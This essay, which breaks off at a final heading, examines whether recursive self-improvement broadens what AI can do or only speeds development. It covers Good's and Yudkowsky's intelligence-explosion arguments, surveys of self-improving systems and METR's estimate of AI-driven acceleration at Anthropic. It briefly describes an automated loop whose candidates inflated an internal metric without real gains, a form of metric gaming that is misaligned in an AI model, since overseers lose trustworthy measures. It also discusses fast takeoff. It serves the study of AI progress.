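# Does recursive self-improvement expand what AI can do, or only shorten development time?

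## What is recursive self-improvement, and what would count as expanding what AI can do?

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then help more with the next round. The idea dates from the 1960s, and for decades nobody knew how to build such systems. By 2026, it at least partly describes how AI companies work. People who study RSI disagree about whether it will only produce the AI systems that human researchers would have built anyway, but sooner, or will lead to kinds of ability that human researchers would not have reached. Some people think this disagreement matters less than it seems, because a large enough gain in speed would change society by itself.

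### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Its developers begin with an architecture, the basic design of the network. Every current frontier model uses some form of the Transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017. In pretraining, the developers feed the network enormous amounts of text and code, and an optimisation procedure adjusts its billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the network predicts the next piece of text well. Post-training then refines the model for particular work such as programming or mathematics, often by rewarding answers that pass a check. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, the international report it covers attributes recent improvements increasingly to post-training. Once the model is in use, its weights normally don't change.

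*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used only about 10% of its research and development compute in 2024 for final training runs, which produce the released models. The rest was experimental compute, which is used to try out ideas.

Researchers track the results of this work with algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. It rises when somebody finds a better method. By 2026, matching the text prediction of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, took about 700 times less compute than it had in 2019, a gain of roughly 2.5 times a year. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so a developer who doubles the compute and finds a method three times as efficient has six times the effective compute. Researchers usually assume that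 the resulting model will be as capable as if the developer had used six times the compute with the old method, but this is only roughly true. Cunningham and colleagues point to evidence that pretraining methods have improved by about 2.5 times a year at the largest scale but by only 1.5 times a year at small scale, so some better methods mainly help developers who also have more compute.

AI systems already do much of the work of building AI models. *When AI builds itself* (2026), by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic, divides that work into engineering (writing the code, setting up the infrastructure, overseeing the training run) and research (deciding what experiments to run, interpreting the results, choosing what to try next). As of May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, up from a low single-digit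 percentage before February 2025. Claude also runs experiments well when a person has set the goal and the measure of success. People still supply most of the judgement about which problems to work on, whether to believe a result, and when to drop a line of work. Researchers call this judgement research taste, and Favaro and Clark consider it unclear whether today's architectures and training methods can produce it.

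### What the term has meant

The classic argument comes from the mathematician Irving John Good. In a 1965 passage quoted in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in all intellectual activities. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

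Good expected this process to do more than speed up ordinary research. In the abstract of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) expected ultraintelligent machines to design all the later ones and asked, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" He had already considered what a new design might make possible. Good (1962) wondered whether programming techniques alone would let people instruct a computer in ordinary typed language, or whether that would take a machine with something of the structure of a brain, including networks that look random. Today's language models take instructions in ordinary language and are neural networks, so the architecture seems to have mattered for this ability.

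The mathematician John von Neumann had described something closer to pure speed, with technological progress accelerating until it approached a "singularity" beyond which human affairs could not continue as people knew them. In the 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge remarked that von Neumann still seemed to be thinking of normal progress. Vinge saw superhuman intellect as the essence of the singularity, and thought that without it people would get a glut of technical riches that they never properly absorbed.

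Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, popularised the phrase "recursive self-improvement" and may have coined it. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), he wrote of "recursive self-enhancement" by a "seed" AI, a program designed to improve itself, and he thought the most likely outcome was an extremely rapid rise to superintelligence. In *Recursive Self-Improvement* (2008), he explained how recursion changes a growth curve. When researchers of constant ability work on a problem, progress is a function of time, y = f(t). When a system improves itself, its rate of progress depends on the level it has already reached, dy/dt = f(y). Similarly, the total interest earned from a bond grows linearly if the saver spends it and exponentially if the saver reinvests it.

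Yudkowsky did not believe that such equations could describe a real AI, but he concluded from their shape that a process that works on itself should either stall or explode, because anything in between would need diminishing returns of exactly the right strength. An optimising compiler, which makes other programs run faster, can speed itself up only once, by perhaps 50%. EURISKO, an early AI program that modified its own rules of thumb, managed a few rounds of improvement and then stalled. AI development in 2026 does not fit neatly into either category. Yudkowsky had in mind a program rewriting its own source code, whereas Claude mostly writes code and runs experiments for a successor that a company then trains, with people still choosing the direction. A mixed process like this can speed up gradually.

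Anthropic reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for an AI system that can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy, and says that nobody has built one. Cunningham and colleagues found the general usage so inconsistent that they set the term aside and defined its parts. They call AI research automatable when AI can make technical improvements at least equal to those of human researchers at the same cost. Acceleration is self-sustaining when AI systems are enough to keep progress speeding up while outside inputs, such as staff and training compute, stay constant. In an intelligence explosion, taken literally, capability goes to infinity in finite time. Each of these can happen without the next. For example, a laboratory could replace every researcher with software and still not accelerate, because new ideas become harder to find or chips are in short supply. Good's "unquestionably"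 was therefore too strong, since whether a real loop keeps accelerating depends on how much each step contributes to the next.

Most published research under the name concerns something more modest. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, sorted 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 by what the system improves and by who checks the improvement. The largest group, 393 papers, covers systems that revise their answers, tools or memory while in use. Another 340 papers train models on data or rewards that the models themselves produced, 318 try to improve the judge that decides what counts as better, and 139 automate research. (The remaining 60 deal with theory, limits and safety.)

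The three authors' main distinction, which applies across all these groups, is between bounded self-refinement and open-ended RSI. In bounded self-refinement, a system improves as measured by a fixed, outside evaluator, such as a test suite or a proof checker. In open-ended RSI, the system also changes the criteria or mechanism of improvement, and no fixed outside evaluator remains. Nearly all 1,250 papers fall into the bounded category. The count is approximate because a single annotator classified the papers, largely with keyword rules, and companies publish only part of what they do. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a smaller tally, where 69% of 45 self-improving systems ran their loop against a target that a machine can check.

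The bounded setting limits what these papers can show about whether self-improvement expands what AI can do or only speeds up development. A test suite written in advance can measure a higher score, but it can't detect an ability that nobody thought to test. A better system also doesn't prove that the improvement process got better. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) found 26 studies that claimed a better improvement procedure, but only 4 had compared the earlier and later procedures from the same starting point on the same budget. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen, 2026), a separate survey with the same title, concluded that systems can keep useful changes and sometimes improve how they produce further ones, but that no study has yet established reliably accelerating self-improvement.

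### The same path with the clock run ahead

Let C(t) stand for what AI can do at date t if human researchers lead the work throughout. On the speed-only view, automated development follows C(f(t)), where f(t) is the date at which human-led work would reach the same point. AI gains the same abilities in the same order, but sooner. On the expansion view, automated development also produces abilities that human-led work on existing architectures would not reach with the same resources.

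Suppose that from the start of 2026 development runs at five times the human-led pace, so that f(t) = 2026 + 5(t − 2026). Then f(2028) = 2036, and a level of capability due at the start of 2036 arrives eight years early. On the speed-only view, AI in 2028 should have the same strengths and gaps that it would otherwise have had in 2036. The speedup so far is less than fivefold. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic's benchmark gains over the last year would have taken two years at the earlier rate. Salvaggio reports that METR credited AI assistance with about 80% of the acceleration, "with substantial uncertainty".

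Recursive self-improvement could speed up development enormously without producing anything that people wouldn't eventually have reached. Yudkowsky worked through an extreme case in *Sustained Strong Recursion*, an essay of December 2008. In it, chip engineers are software running on the chips they design, and chip speed doubles with every 18 months of their working time. The first doubling takes 18 calendar months, the next takes nine, the one after that four and a half, and the total approaches 36 months. If y is the engineers' elapsed working time, then dy/dt = e^y, and the solution y = −ln(K − t) becomes infinite at the date K. Physical limits would stop this long before then, but ordinary engineers would in time have reached every chip on the curve that physics allows. Yudkowsky thought the case missed the interesting part of the problem because it dealt with "merely faster" minds and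 left out smarter ones. Conversely, an automated laboratory might work at a human pace and still find things people would have missed.

C(f(t)) is hard to test against evidence. Suppose C is a single rising number, such as a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research group Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks. If the automated path reaches a score in 2028 that people would have reached in 2041, we can set f(2028) = 2041 and count the result as faster development. Some f will always fit unless the score is higher than human-led research would ever reach. Below that limit, we can distinguish the two views only if C records many abilities separately. An AI with the mathematics of 2045 and the practical judgement of 2029 would match no single date on the human-led path. We could give each ability its own f, and Cunningham and colleagues do something like this when they separate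 narrow capabilities, which help with algorithms and other easily checked work, from broad ones that matter across the economy. But each additional f weakens the claim that the sequence stays the same.

The phrase "with the same resources" also needs care, because human-led developers would have had ten years of new chips by 2036, while automated developers would have had only two by 2028. Suppose training compute grows fourfold a year, which is near its historical rate, and methods become three times as efficient each year, which is one of the estimates Cunningham and colleagues use. If AI makes the search for methods five times faster but doesn't increase the supply of chips, then in two years efficiency rises by a factor of 3^10 and compute by only 4^2. The human-led path would reach that much effective compute after about five and a half years, in the middle of 2031. So making research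 five times faster makes progress in capability a little under three times faster, unless AI also speeds up the growth of compute.

Whether a discovery counts as an expansion also depends on which human research we compare it with. People invented the Transformer and may well invent its successor, which Anthropic says progress might eventually require. If an automated laboratory finds that successor in 2028 and people would have found it in 2034, the discovery expands what AI can do compared with human work on existing architectures, but only arrives six years sooner compared with human research in general.

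The speed-only view also can hardly be wrong unless it comes with a deadline. An AI design is a finite text, made up of a program and a training recipe. People with unlimited time would eventually find every such text, so anything an automated laboratory discovers appears somewhere on C, whether in 2040 or in the year 40,000. People who say "only faster" don't have a date as late as 40,000 in mind. Their claim has substance only if it means that human researchers with comparable compute and data would have made the same discovery within a stated period, say 20 or 50 years. A longer period makes the claim easier to defend.

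Yudkowsky's comparison with chimpanzees suggests that some gaps in ability would remain after any such period. A chimpanzee has around a quarter of a human's cranial capacity, but it cannot do in four years what a human does in one, or in a hundred years what a human does in ninety-five. People who think recursive self-improvement only shortens development time doubt that any AI system would surpass human researchers in this way.

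### Three readings of "new capability class"

The expansion view relies on the idea of a capability class, meaning a kind of task or learning that earlier systems could not manage, rather than a higher score on tasks they could partly do. People mean at least three different things by this, and a system can meet one definition without meeting the others.

By one test, a class of tasks is new if no existing system can do it at any practical budget, even with thousands of attempts, better tools and weeks of computing. Much of what looks new fails this test. Within two years, models went from solving a few per cent of the problems in SWE-bench, a collection of real software bugs, to solving nearly all of them, but a model that solves a few per cent can already do that kind of task. Longer tasks are harder to classify. According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 3 could complete software tasks that take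 people about four minutes in March 2024, and two years later Claude Opus 4.6 could complete tasks that take people twelve hours. Perhaps Opus 3 could not have completed a twelve-hour task at any budget. If so, largely human-led development produced a new class quite recently, and the appearance of another in 2028 would not by itself favour the expansion view. To favour it, the class would have to be one that human-led work would not have reached by the deadline.

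Economists and forecasters may prefer to look at the slope of the line relating compute to capability. Across many orders of magnitude of training compute, the ECI score has risen almost in proportion to the logarithm of compute. On the fit that Cunningham and colleagues use, ten times the compute adds about 15 points. A method that saves the same proportion of compute at every scale shifts this line sideways. That is equivalent to buying more chips, so it counts as speed. No fixed quantity of chips is equivalent to a steeper slope, because each further tenfold increase in compute would then add more capability than it used to. By this standard, nothing so far is clearly a new class, including twelve-hour tasks. However, estimates of training compute are uncertain for models released since 2024, which weakens this evidence. Methods that help more at large scale than at small scale would also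 already steepen the line somewhat.

Other people care less about scores than about how a system learns. A new employee picks up a job's unwritten procedures from a few examples and remembers them. Today's models can store notes in an outside memory. Some researchers also update a model's weights during use, which Chen and colleagues call test-time training, but those updates typically last only for a session. Lasting learning from a few examples would be a different kind of ability even if the system's benchmark scores stayed on the old trend. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, are the disputed recent case of a new class of ability. Cunningham and colleagues identify lasting learning from a few examples as one way narrow progress could suddenly become broad. A system optimising only for benchmarks might happen upon an algorithm that learns from few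 examples and updates its weights in use.

Suppose an automated laboratory releases such a system in 2028, with an ECI score that its compute would have predicted. It would be a new class of system judged by how it learns, but not judged by the slope. Judged by money, it would be only cheaper, not new, if somebody could have got the same result from an older model by generating a million practice examples and retraining it at great expense. Now suppose a different system carries a software project for six months without help but learns the same way as its predecessors. It might well be new by the test of money, but not by the test of learning. In either case, two people who agreed on every fact about the system could still disagree about whether it expanded what AI can do, because they were using different tests.

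### Whether classes are real

A sceptic can answer that capability is continuous and that classes are artefacts of measurement. Suppose a task has 20 steps and every step must succeed. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes about 1% of its attempts. At 90% per step it completes 12%, and at 98% it completes 67%. The underlying skill rose gradually, but someone who ran a few trials at the start and a few more at the end would report that a new ability had suddenly appeared. The nearly straight line between the logarithm of compute and the ECI score fits this view well.

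This is a serious problem for the test of money, where the boundary of a class moves with how much somebody will spend. The slope test avoids this problem because it already treats capability as continuous and measures only whether its relation to compute has changed. The objection also has little force when the criterion is a different kind of learning, because whether a system's weights change in use, and whether the change lasts, depend on its design and not on the choice of pass mark. The smooth index is also weaker evidence than it looks, because it averages over tests that people have already written.

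A gradual change in a cause can produce a sharp change in its effect. Yudkowsky gives the example of a nuclear chain reaction, which dies out if each neutron leads to 0.9994 further neutrons on average but grows if each leads to 1.0006. Research taste might behave the same way. Slightly better choices of experiments could turn a research programme that wanders into one that builds on its own results, though nobody has shown that this happens. Sceptics can fairly demand that people who expect expansion name beforehand the ability they expect AI to gain and the test that would show it.

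### When speed might be enough

If the speed-only view is right and 2028 brings the same AI that would otherwise have arrived in 2036, schools, courts, regulators and employers would have two years to make adjustments they would otherwise have spread over ten. People who hold the third position consider that change in pace important in itself, and they worry about the glut of unabsorbed riches that Vinge treated as the lesser outcome. Cunningham and colleagues write that a self-sustaining acceleration "could compress generations of progress into short periods of time". They expect faster change to mean a harder transition. They also warn that a small technical lead could turn into a large difference in power between companies or states, and that there would be less time to put safeguards in place.

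Anthropic expects major changes even if AI capabilities froze at their mid-2026 level. In the first weeks of its Project Glasswing, one of its models found more than ten thousand serious flaws in widely used software, and the defenders' main problem became patching flaws fast enough rather than finding them. Patching is a modest example of a step that does not speed up as much as the lab's work. Favaro and Clark name some steps that cannot be hurried at all, such as learning what a drug does over decades of use or waiting for an election whose date is set by the constitution.

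## Why might automated development only speed up progress within existing architectures?

Several writers argued in 2026 that automated research would make AI development faster without taking it anywhere new. Most of them give only part of the argument, but the parts fit together:

1. AI systems do research well where results are cheap to check.
2. Cheap checks favour tuning, meaning small adjustments to what already exists.
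3. The gains from tuning run down as researchers use up the easy ones.
4. New architectures are expensive to test, and deciding which ones to test takes research taste, which AI systems mostly lack.
5. Therefore automated development goes faster along its current path but does not leave it.

In *The Myth of Recursive AI Self-Improvement*, Pickering (2026) accepts that models speed up each round of development by writing code, generating training data and helping to evaluate their successors. But he thinks the structure of the process stays the same, because people still choose the objectives and define the training loop. That describes much of the work in 2026, but it doesn't show that the results will stay within existing architectures, since people also chose the objectives when the field moved from older networks to the Transformer.

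If all four premises held, automated development would achieve less than the speed-only view claims. Suppose human researchers would have found a successor to the Transformer in 2033. A laboratory that can automate only tuning might tune models as well in 2028 as human researchers would have in 2036, but it would still lack the successor. Its AI would therefore not match what human researchers would have built by any date. Getting the AI of 2036 eight years early would also require finding the new architecture sooner.

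### Where checking is cheap

Results are easy to check when a program can identify the better ones without human help. Chen, Wang and Qu rank the signals used for such checks by reliability, from proof checkers at the top to a model's assessment of its own work at the bottom, and find that self-improvement has been strongest where the signals are most reliable. The best results come from systems that propose programs and score them automatically. FunSearch found new mathematical constructions this way, and AlphaEvolve found faster code for the matrix multiplications in Google's AI infrastructure. Systems that must judge whether a finding is new or important have been much less dependable.

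Salvaggio traces many recent gains in coding and mathematics to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, post-training that relies on checkable answers. He considers these gains real, but he doesn't think they show that models are gaining the other abilities they would need to improve themselves. He therefore asks what the "self" in recursive self-improvement is. Any such loop needs a signal that separates better from worse, and something has to produce that signal and sometimes change it. If people write the tests, we could say that the "self" includes them as well as the model.

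Running more copies of the model may not help much. Copies with the same training tend to converge on the same ideas, and Salvaggio compares the result to microphone feedback. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert similarly argues in *Lossy self-improvement* (2026), an essay in his newsletter Interconnects, that ten thousand agents in a data centre draw on much the same range of solutions, so each additional agent adds less.

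In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that results in AI research are easy to check. Laboratories want recipes that train better models and don't much care why they work. Patel concludes that the ability to solve long lists of well-defined problems is worth more to them than to mathematicians, who mainly want understanding. Cindy Wu objected on X that somebody has to define a metric before an AI can improve on it, and that turning fuzzy goals into measures that no system can game is most of the work. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel offered measures that don't assume a particular design, such as how quickly a system masters a video game it has never seen. A system that learned from few examples should do well on that test, but a new architecture would need a training run before it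 could play at all, so the test takes more compute than it seems to.

Some evidence suggests that an automated loop can detect when its measure of progress has become unreliable. Chen, Wang and Qu describe A-Evolve-Training, a system that spent several weeks improving the post-training of a 30-billion-parameter model without human help. Partway through, new candidates set records on its internal measure but did no better on an outside test. The system then began to count high internal scores against a candidate. It finished eighth of roughly 4,000 on a public leaderboard. However, people had chosen the goal and the range of changes it could try.

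Checking may also get harder as AI improves, because human experts will no longer be able to supply better examples than the AI's own. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* predicts that this will slow recursive self-improvement without stopping it. Reinforcement learning can already produce better-than-human data, and a model can produce better examples by thinking for longer. But reinforcement learning needs a reliable way to score results, so this argument is strongest in fields where results were already easy to check.

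### Why cheap checks favour small changes

Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch program uses an agent to tune the training code for a small Transformer. The agent edits the code, runs a short test, and keeps whatever improves the score. According to *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand*, an essay about what might follow the Transformer, the agent found about 20 improvements to code that Karpathy had already tuned carefully. Together they cut the time needed to train a model to GPT-2's level by 11%, or a little over half a per cent each. The changes also worked on larger models, but they were refinements of a Transformer.

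Much of post-training also extends an existing recipe. *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (invertedpassion, 2026) describes companies that divide the economy into narrow specialities, such as cross-border leveraged buyouts, and hire an expert in each to design a simulated workplace with tasks and success criteria. Frontier laboratories buy thousands of these environments to train their agents. AI agents can now speed up the whole process, starting with the expert interview. Each new environment can add a skill while the learning method stays the same, and invertedpassion expects the resulting AI to be jagged, strong at some tasks and weak at others.

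Small tests can also lead an agent to reject a good architecture. Suppose a new design needs 1.3 times as much compute as the Transformer to get the same result in a small test, but this ratio falls by a fifth with every tenfold increase in scale. At ten times the scale, the two designs are nearly level (1.3 × 0.8 = 1.04). At ten thousand times the scale, the new design needs only about half as much compute as the Transformer (1.3 × 0.8^4 ≈ 0.53). An agent that runs only the small test will discard it. This would do more than delay progress, because an advantage that grows with compute could meet the slope test for a new capability class. Some real pretraining methods seem to behave this way.

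An agent could avoid the mistake by testing at several scales and following the trend. Runs at one, ten and a hundred times the smallest scale would show the relative cost falling from 1.30 to 1.04 to 0.83. Together they would use a little over a hundred times the compute of the single test, so the bias comes partly from how much compute people allow for each idea.

Narrow tests that need little compute have also identified general advances. As Patel points out, researchers designed the Transformer to beat existing systems at translation, and it turned out to be good at predicting text and generating images too. Developers first worked on reasoning models with school mathematics and simple programming problems, and the method then proved useful much more widely. Automated searches have already gone beyond adjusting settings. Chen, Wang and Qu mention POISE, which discovers new reinforcement-learning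 algorithms for training language models, and EVOM, which evolves the architectures of networks that learn to choose actions. Selecting designs by their scores on small tests can therefore turn up a new one, if a person or system proposes it. At present, automated research seems to favour tuning largely because agents usually propose small changes, which short tests can judge fairly.

### Whether the gains run down

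AutoML, which searched automatically for better architectures and settings, drew great enthusiasm during Lambert's doctorate from 2017 to 2022, but it never changed his job. He expects language models to do more than AutoML did, but he estimates that over 90% of the challenge in doing post-training well lies in gaining the last 1–3% of performance without damaging the model's other abilities. He also cites Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen's "complexity brake", the idea that each advance in understanding intelligence makes the next one harder. Lambert expects progress to look more linear than exponential in hindsight.

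An older blog post from Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) shows how diminishing returns could slow growth. If intelligence improves at a rate proportional to its own logarithm, it grows roughly as T log T over time T, which is barely faster than linear growth. The post calls it very plausible that designing machines has diminishing returns like those in chess, but acknowledges that nobody can be sure.

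Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist who is usually optimistic about technology, estimates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) that the self-improvement loop would need to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. He argues that good ideas get harder to find and that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources. Naam also saw no signs of acceleration in September 2026, but in November METR estimated that Anthropic's rate of progress had doubled. His estimate could still be right, since a weak loop can speed up research once without making it keep accelerating. He acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he could be making the same mistake.

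Diminishing returns in one line of work don't have to slow the whole field. Lambert himself describes recent progress as a series of curves that rise steeply and then flatten. Developers scaled up to models like GPT-4 in 2023, added reasoning models by 2025, and were improving the whole workflow of AI development in 2026. If another curve begins whenever one flattens, overall progress can continue. Falling returns from tuning would also give laboratories a reason to move researchers, agents and compute to less familiar designs. The argument therefore depends heavily on whether automated researchers could find the next productive line of work.

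### Finding and testing a new architecture

The essay *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* distinguishes "paradigm-exploitation" from "paradigm-generation", which means creating new abstractions and working them back into training and research. Its author thinks current systems are especially good at exploiting an existing paradigm when feedback is plentiful, but is less sure that this ability carries over to generating a new one. The essay claims diminishing returns only for the current paradigm, and it allows that recursive self-improvement might itself be the way out of that paradigm. The author also partly concedes the expansion view, since he or she expects AI to help find new architectures in the coming decade, at first through people and agents working together on problems that neither could solve alone.

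An architecture better than the Transformer may well exist. *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, betting that an undiscovered architecture would improve on the Transformer as much as the Transformer improved on its predecessors. The essay also cites proofs that some of the Transformer's worst properties are mathematical limits that engineering cannot remove. But a successor would have to run well on existing chips, as the Transformer did when it displaced networks that were harder to run in parallel. It would also have to compete with a Transformer that has had years of tuning, and automated tuning makes that harder every month.

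However, researchers working on alternatives to the Transformer can use the same tools. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models, favours neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit logical rules. Even if he is right that language models can never reach general intelligence, they could still help researchers develop neurosymbolic systems by writing code, running experiments, and making unfamiliar designs run faster on existing chips.

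I find no good answer to this in the sceptics' case as far as labour is concerned.

 

Researchers outside the main paradigm usually have much less compute, and agents that write code do not supply more chips. Lambert adds that people at the top of AI companies decide which ideas get resources. He thinks this causes little friction for today's small improvements, which use less than $1 million of resources a day, but he doubts that a company would give AI systems billions of dollars of compute to experiment with end to end.

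Cheaper experiments could loosen this constraint. If algorithmic efficiency keeps rising 2.5-fold a year, a test that costs $10 million today will cost about $640,000 in three years, and a laboratory might try an idea that once looked too risky. But some of the gain would come from tuning specific to the Transformer, which would not make a very different design cheaper to test.

Even when experiments are easy to run, somebody has to choose among them. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) found that agents did all the engineering for two open research questions but made no substantial progress on the questions themselves. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (2026), a discussion hosted by Patel, the OpenAI co-founder John Schulman said that weak judgement and poor self-checking still hold models back. He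 also observed that each new model catches up with people in some areas, and research taste could be one of them. Taste is partly the ability to predict which experiments will work. An automated laboratory would run thousands of experiments, and its developers could train a model on the results.

Chen, Wang and Qu think this kind of training could address only part of the problem. Judging a proposed direction is a form of checking, and researchers can already test it, but it is harder to test whether a system can come up with worthwhile questions or notice that an old question no longer matters. They describe a failure called frame lock-in, in which a loop reliably and honestly pursues an objective that is no longer worthwhile. In one study they cite, records of past failures sped up agents' work but could keep a capable agent from trying a different approach.

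Patel suspects that a new architecture may require less originality than people assume. Researchers had already identified attention, the Transformer's central mechanism, before the Transformer was introduced in 2017. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas told him that someone could have invented it two years earlier. If persistence and a wide knowledge of existing ideas would have been enough, AI agents might be well suited to finding the Transformer's successor. The invention probably looks easier in hindsight, since researchers in 2015 did not know which of many promising ideas to combine.

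Some sceptics find it implausible that an AI could discover how to learn the way a child does when it can't learn that way itself. But designers don't need to have the abilities they design. Programmers who could never beat a grandmaster have written chess programs that do.

### Doubting a fast takeoff is a different claim

In a fast takeoff, AI would go from helping with research to far surpassing people within a year, or perhaps within days. Many of the sceptics' arguments are about this pace, not about whether new kinds of ability will appear. For example, Lambert appeals to Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design for tasks that can only partly be sped up. If a fraction p of the work becomes n times faster, the whole becomes 1/((1 − p) + p/n) times faster. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* considers a process that is 95% automated. Even if the automated part took no time, the remaining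 5% would limit the speedup to a factor of 20. That limit is a serious obstacle to a fast takeoff, but a twentyfold speedup could still lead to a new architecture, whereas tuning might not, even if it became a thousand times faster.

Of these writers, Lambert comes closest to accepting the whole speed-only argument. He worries that AI will make the field extremely good at improving scores on existing metrics without producing the paradigm shifts needed for continual learning or for world models, which represent how an environment behaves. Yet he thinks AI could soon be able to replace most remote workers. Naam estimates the strength of the self-improvement loop and remains open to breakthroughs. Salvaggio questions whether the loop can supply its own signals and variety, which he calls difficult but not impossible. *Musings* doubts that the wider economy will see a super-exponential takeoff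 this decade, even if models continue to improve rapidly.

In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance to an intelligence explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040. But he also expected that by 2027 AI would beat any video game on Steam, a large online game store, and control robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed. Both could count as new abilities, and they would arrive without a fast takeoff.

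In the earlier discussion that Patel hosted, Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, described a possible outcome closer to the speed-only conclusion. In it, AI becomes extremely good at everything people can put into a benchmark or training environment, but a gap between those settings and the real world persists. Millidge thought this unlikely because reinforcement learning already generalises to some extent in practice. Charlie O'Neill, who heads model training at the company Baseten, said the outcome depends on how far the Transformer with reinforcement learning is from the best learner that could run on a chip, a distance nobody knows.

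### Which premises are empirical

Researchers can test most of the argument by comparing automated research in fields where checking a result takes little time and compute with fields where it takes a lot, and by seeing whether agents find more unusual designs when they have the compute to test ideas at several scales. Experts disagree about how quickly the gains diminish, which is also an empirical question. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* identifies two possible obstacles to an explosive loop, the growing difficulty of finding new algorithms and the dependence of software progress on compute, and calls for experiments on the question.

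Research taste and the cost of testing an architecture are measurable too, but both can change quickly. The speed-only argument is a prediction, so its premises must remain true as AI improves. Evidence that agents had poor research taste in 2026 would give only limited support to the argument for 2028.

Researchers cannot determine by measurement alone where an existing architecture ends. Lambert expects AI systems to progress from writing low-level chip code to "deciding on architectures", and he still counts this as basic research and optimisation. If an automated laboratory kept the Transformer's attention mechanism but replaced everything around it, some researchers would call the result a better Transformer and others would call it a new architecture.

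## How much has AI sped up AI development so far?

The most detailed public measurement is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. From 12 August to 29 October, a METR team equal to about two and a half full-time people examined Anthropic's internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, and interviewed about fifteen employees. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of AI models.

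### Where the doubling comes from

The published part of the case uses AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The real uncertainty is wider than that interval, because the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, as Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. METR also had to choose which models to include and how to treat the difficulty of the tasks. Other choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fitted the data about equally well. METR wrote that it would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3.

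Anthropic's public models alone could be explained by a single jump in progress, with the large model Mythos, and no other change in pace. A lasting change looked more plausible once METR added unreleased internal models, dating each from the day most employees could use it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks the internal models rule out the single-jump explanation. But progress may have both jumped and sped up. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits well.

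Outsiders can check little beyond this graph. Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. METR kept control of its conclusions but acknowledged that readers have to rely on its judgement more than they should. METR worked from records and interviews and did not ask to try the unreleased models.

### Whether AI caused it

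METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the overall rate is 1.9 times the old one, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, so AI alone would have made Anthropic about 1.7 times as fast. Anthropic's staff disagreed about the share, and one told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR also thought that causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

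Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, which leaves experimental compute as a possible explanation. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that if AI made researchers more productive, Anthropic had a strong reason to buy them more compute for testing ideas. Counting that purchase separately brings AI's share of the acceleration below 50%. Whether to count it separately depends on the question. If AI's usefulness prompted the purchase, AI was still part of the cause, but a company that could not buy the chips would not get the same acceleration.

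Another objection is that Anthropic may have gotten the same benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning as OpenAI, but a year later. When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. After METR's report came out, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist suggested the reinforcement learning explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. The slope of OpenAI's ECI trend roughly doubled in 2024, around the introduction of reasoning models, when coding agents were too weak to be the cause. Anthropic's trend showed no break that year, but its slope doubled in late 2025.

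I think this is the strongest objection to crediting AI that anyone can make from public data.

If AI provided only a one-time benefit, Anthropic's new trend should stay straight, but if AI's contribution is growing, the trend should become even steeper. METR may have seen evidence against the objection, but its reasons for crediting AI are redacted.

### Longer tasks

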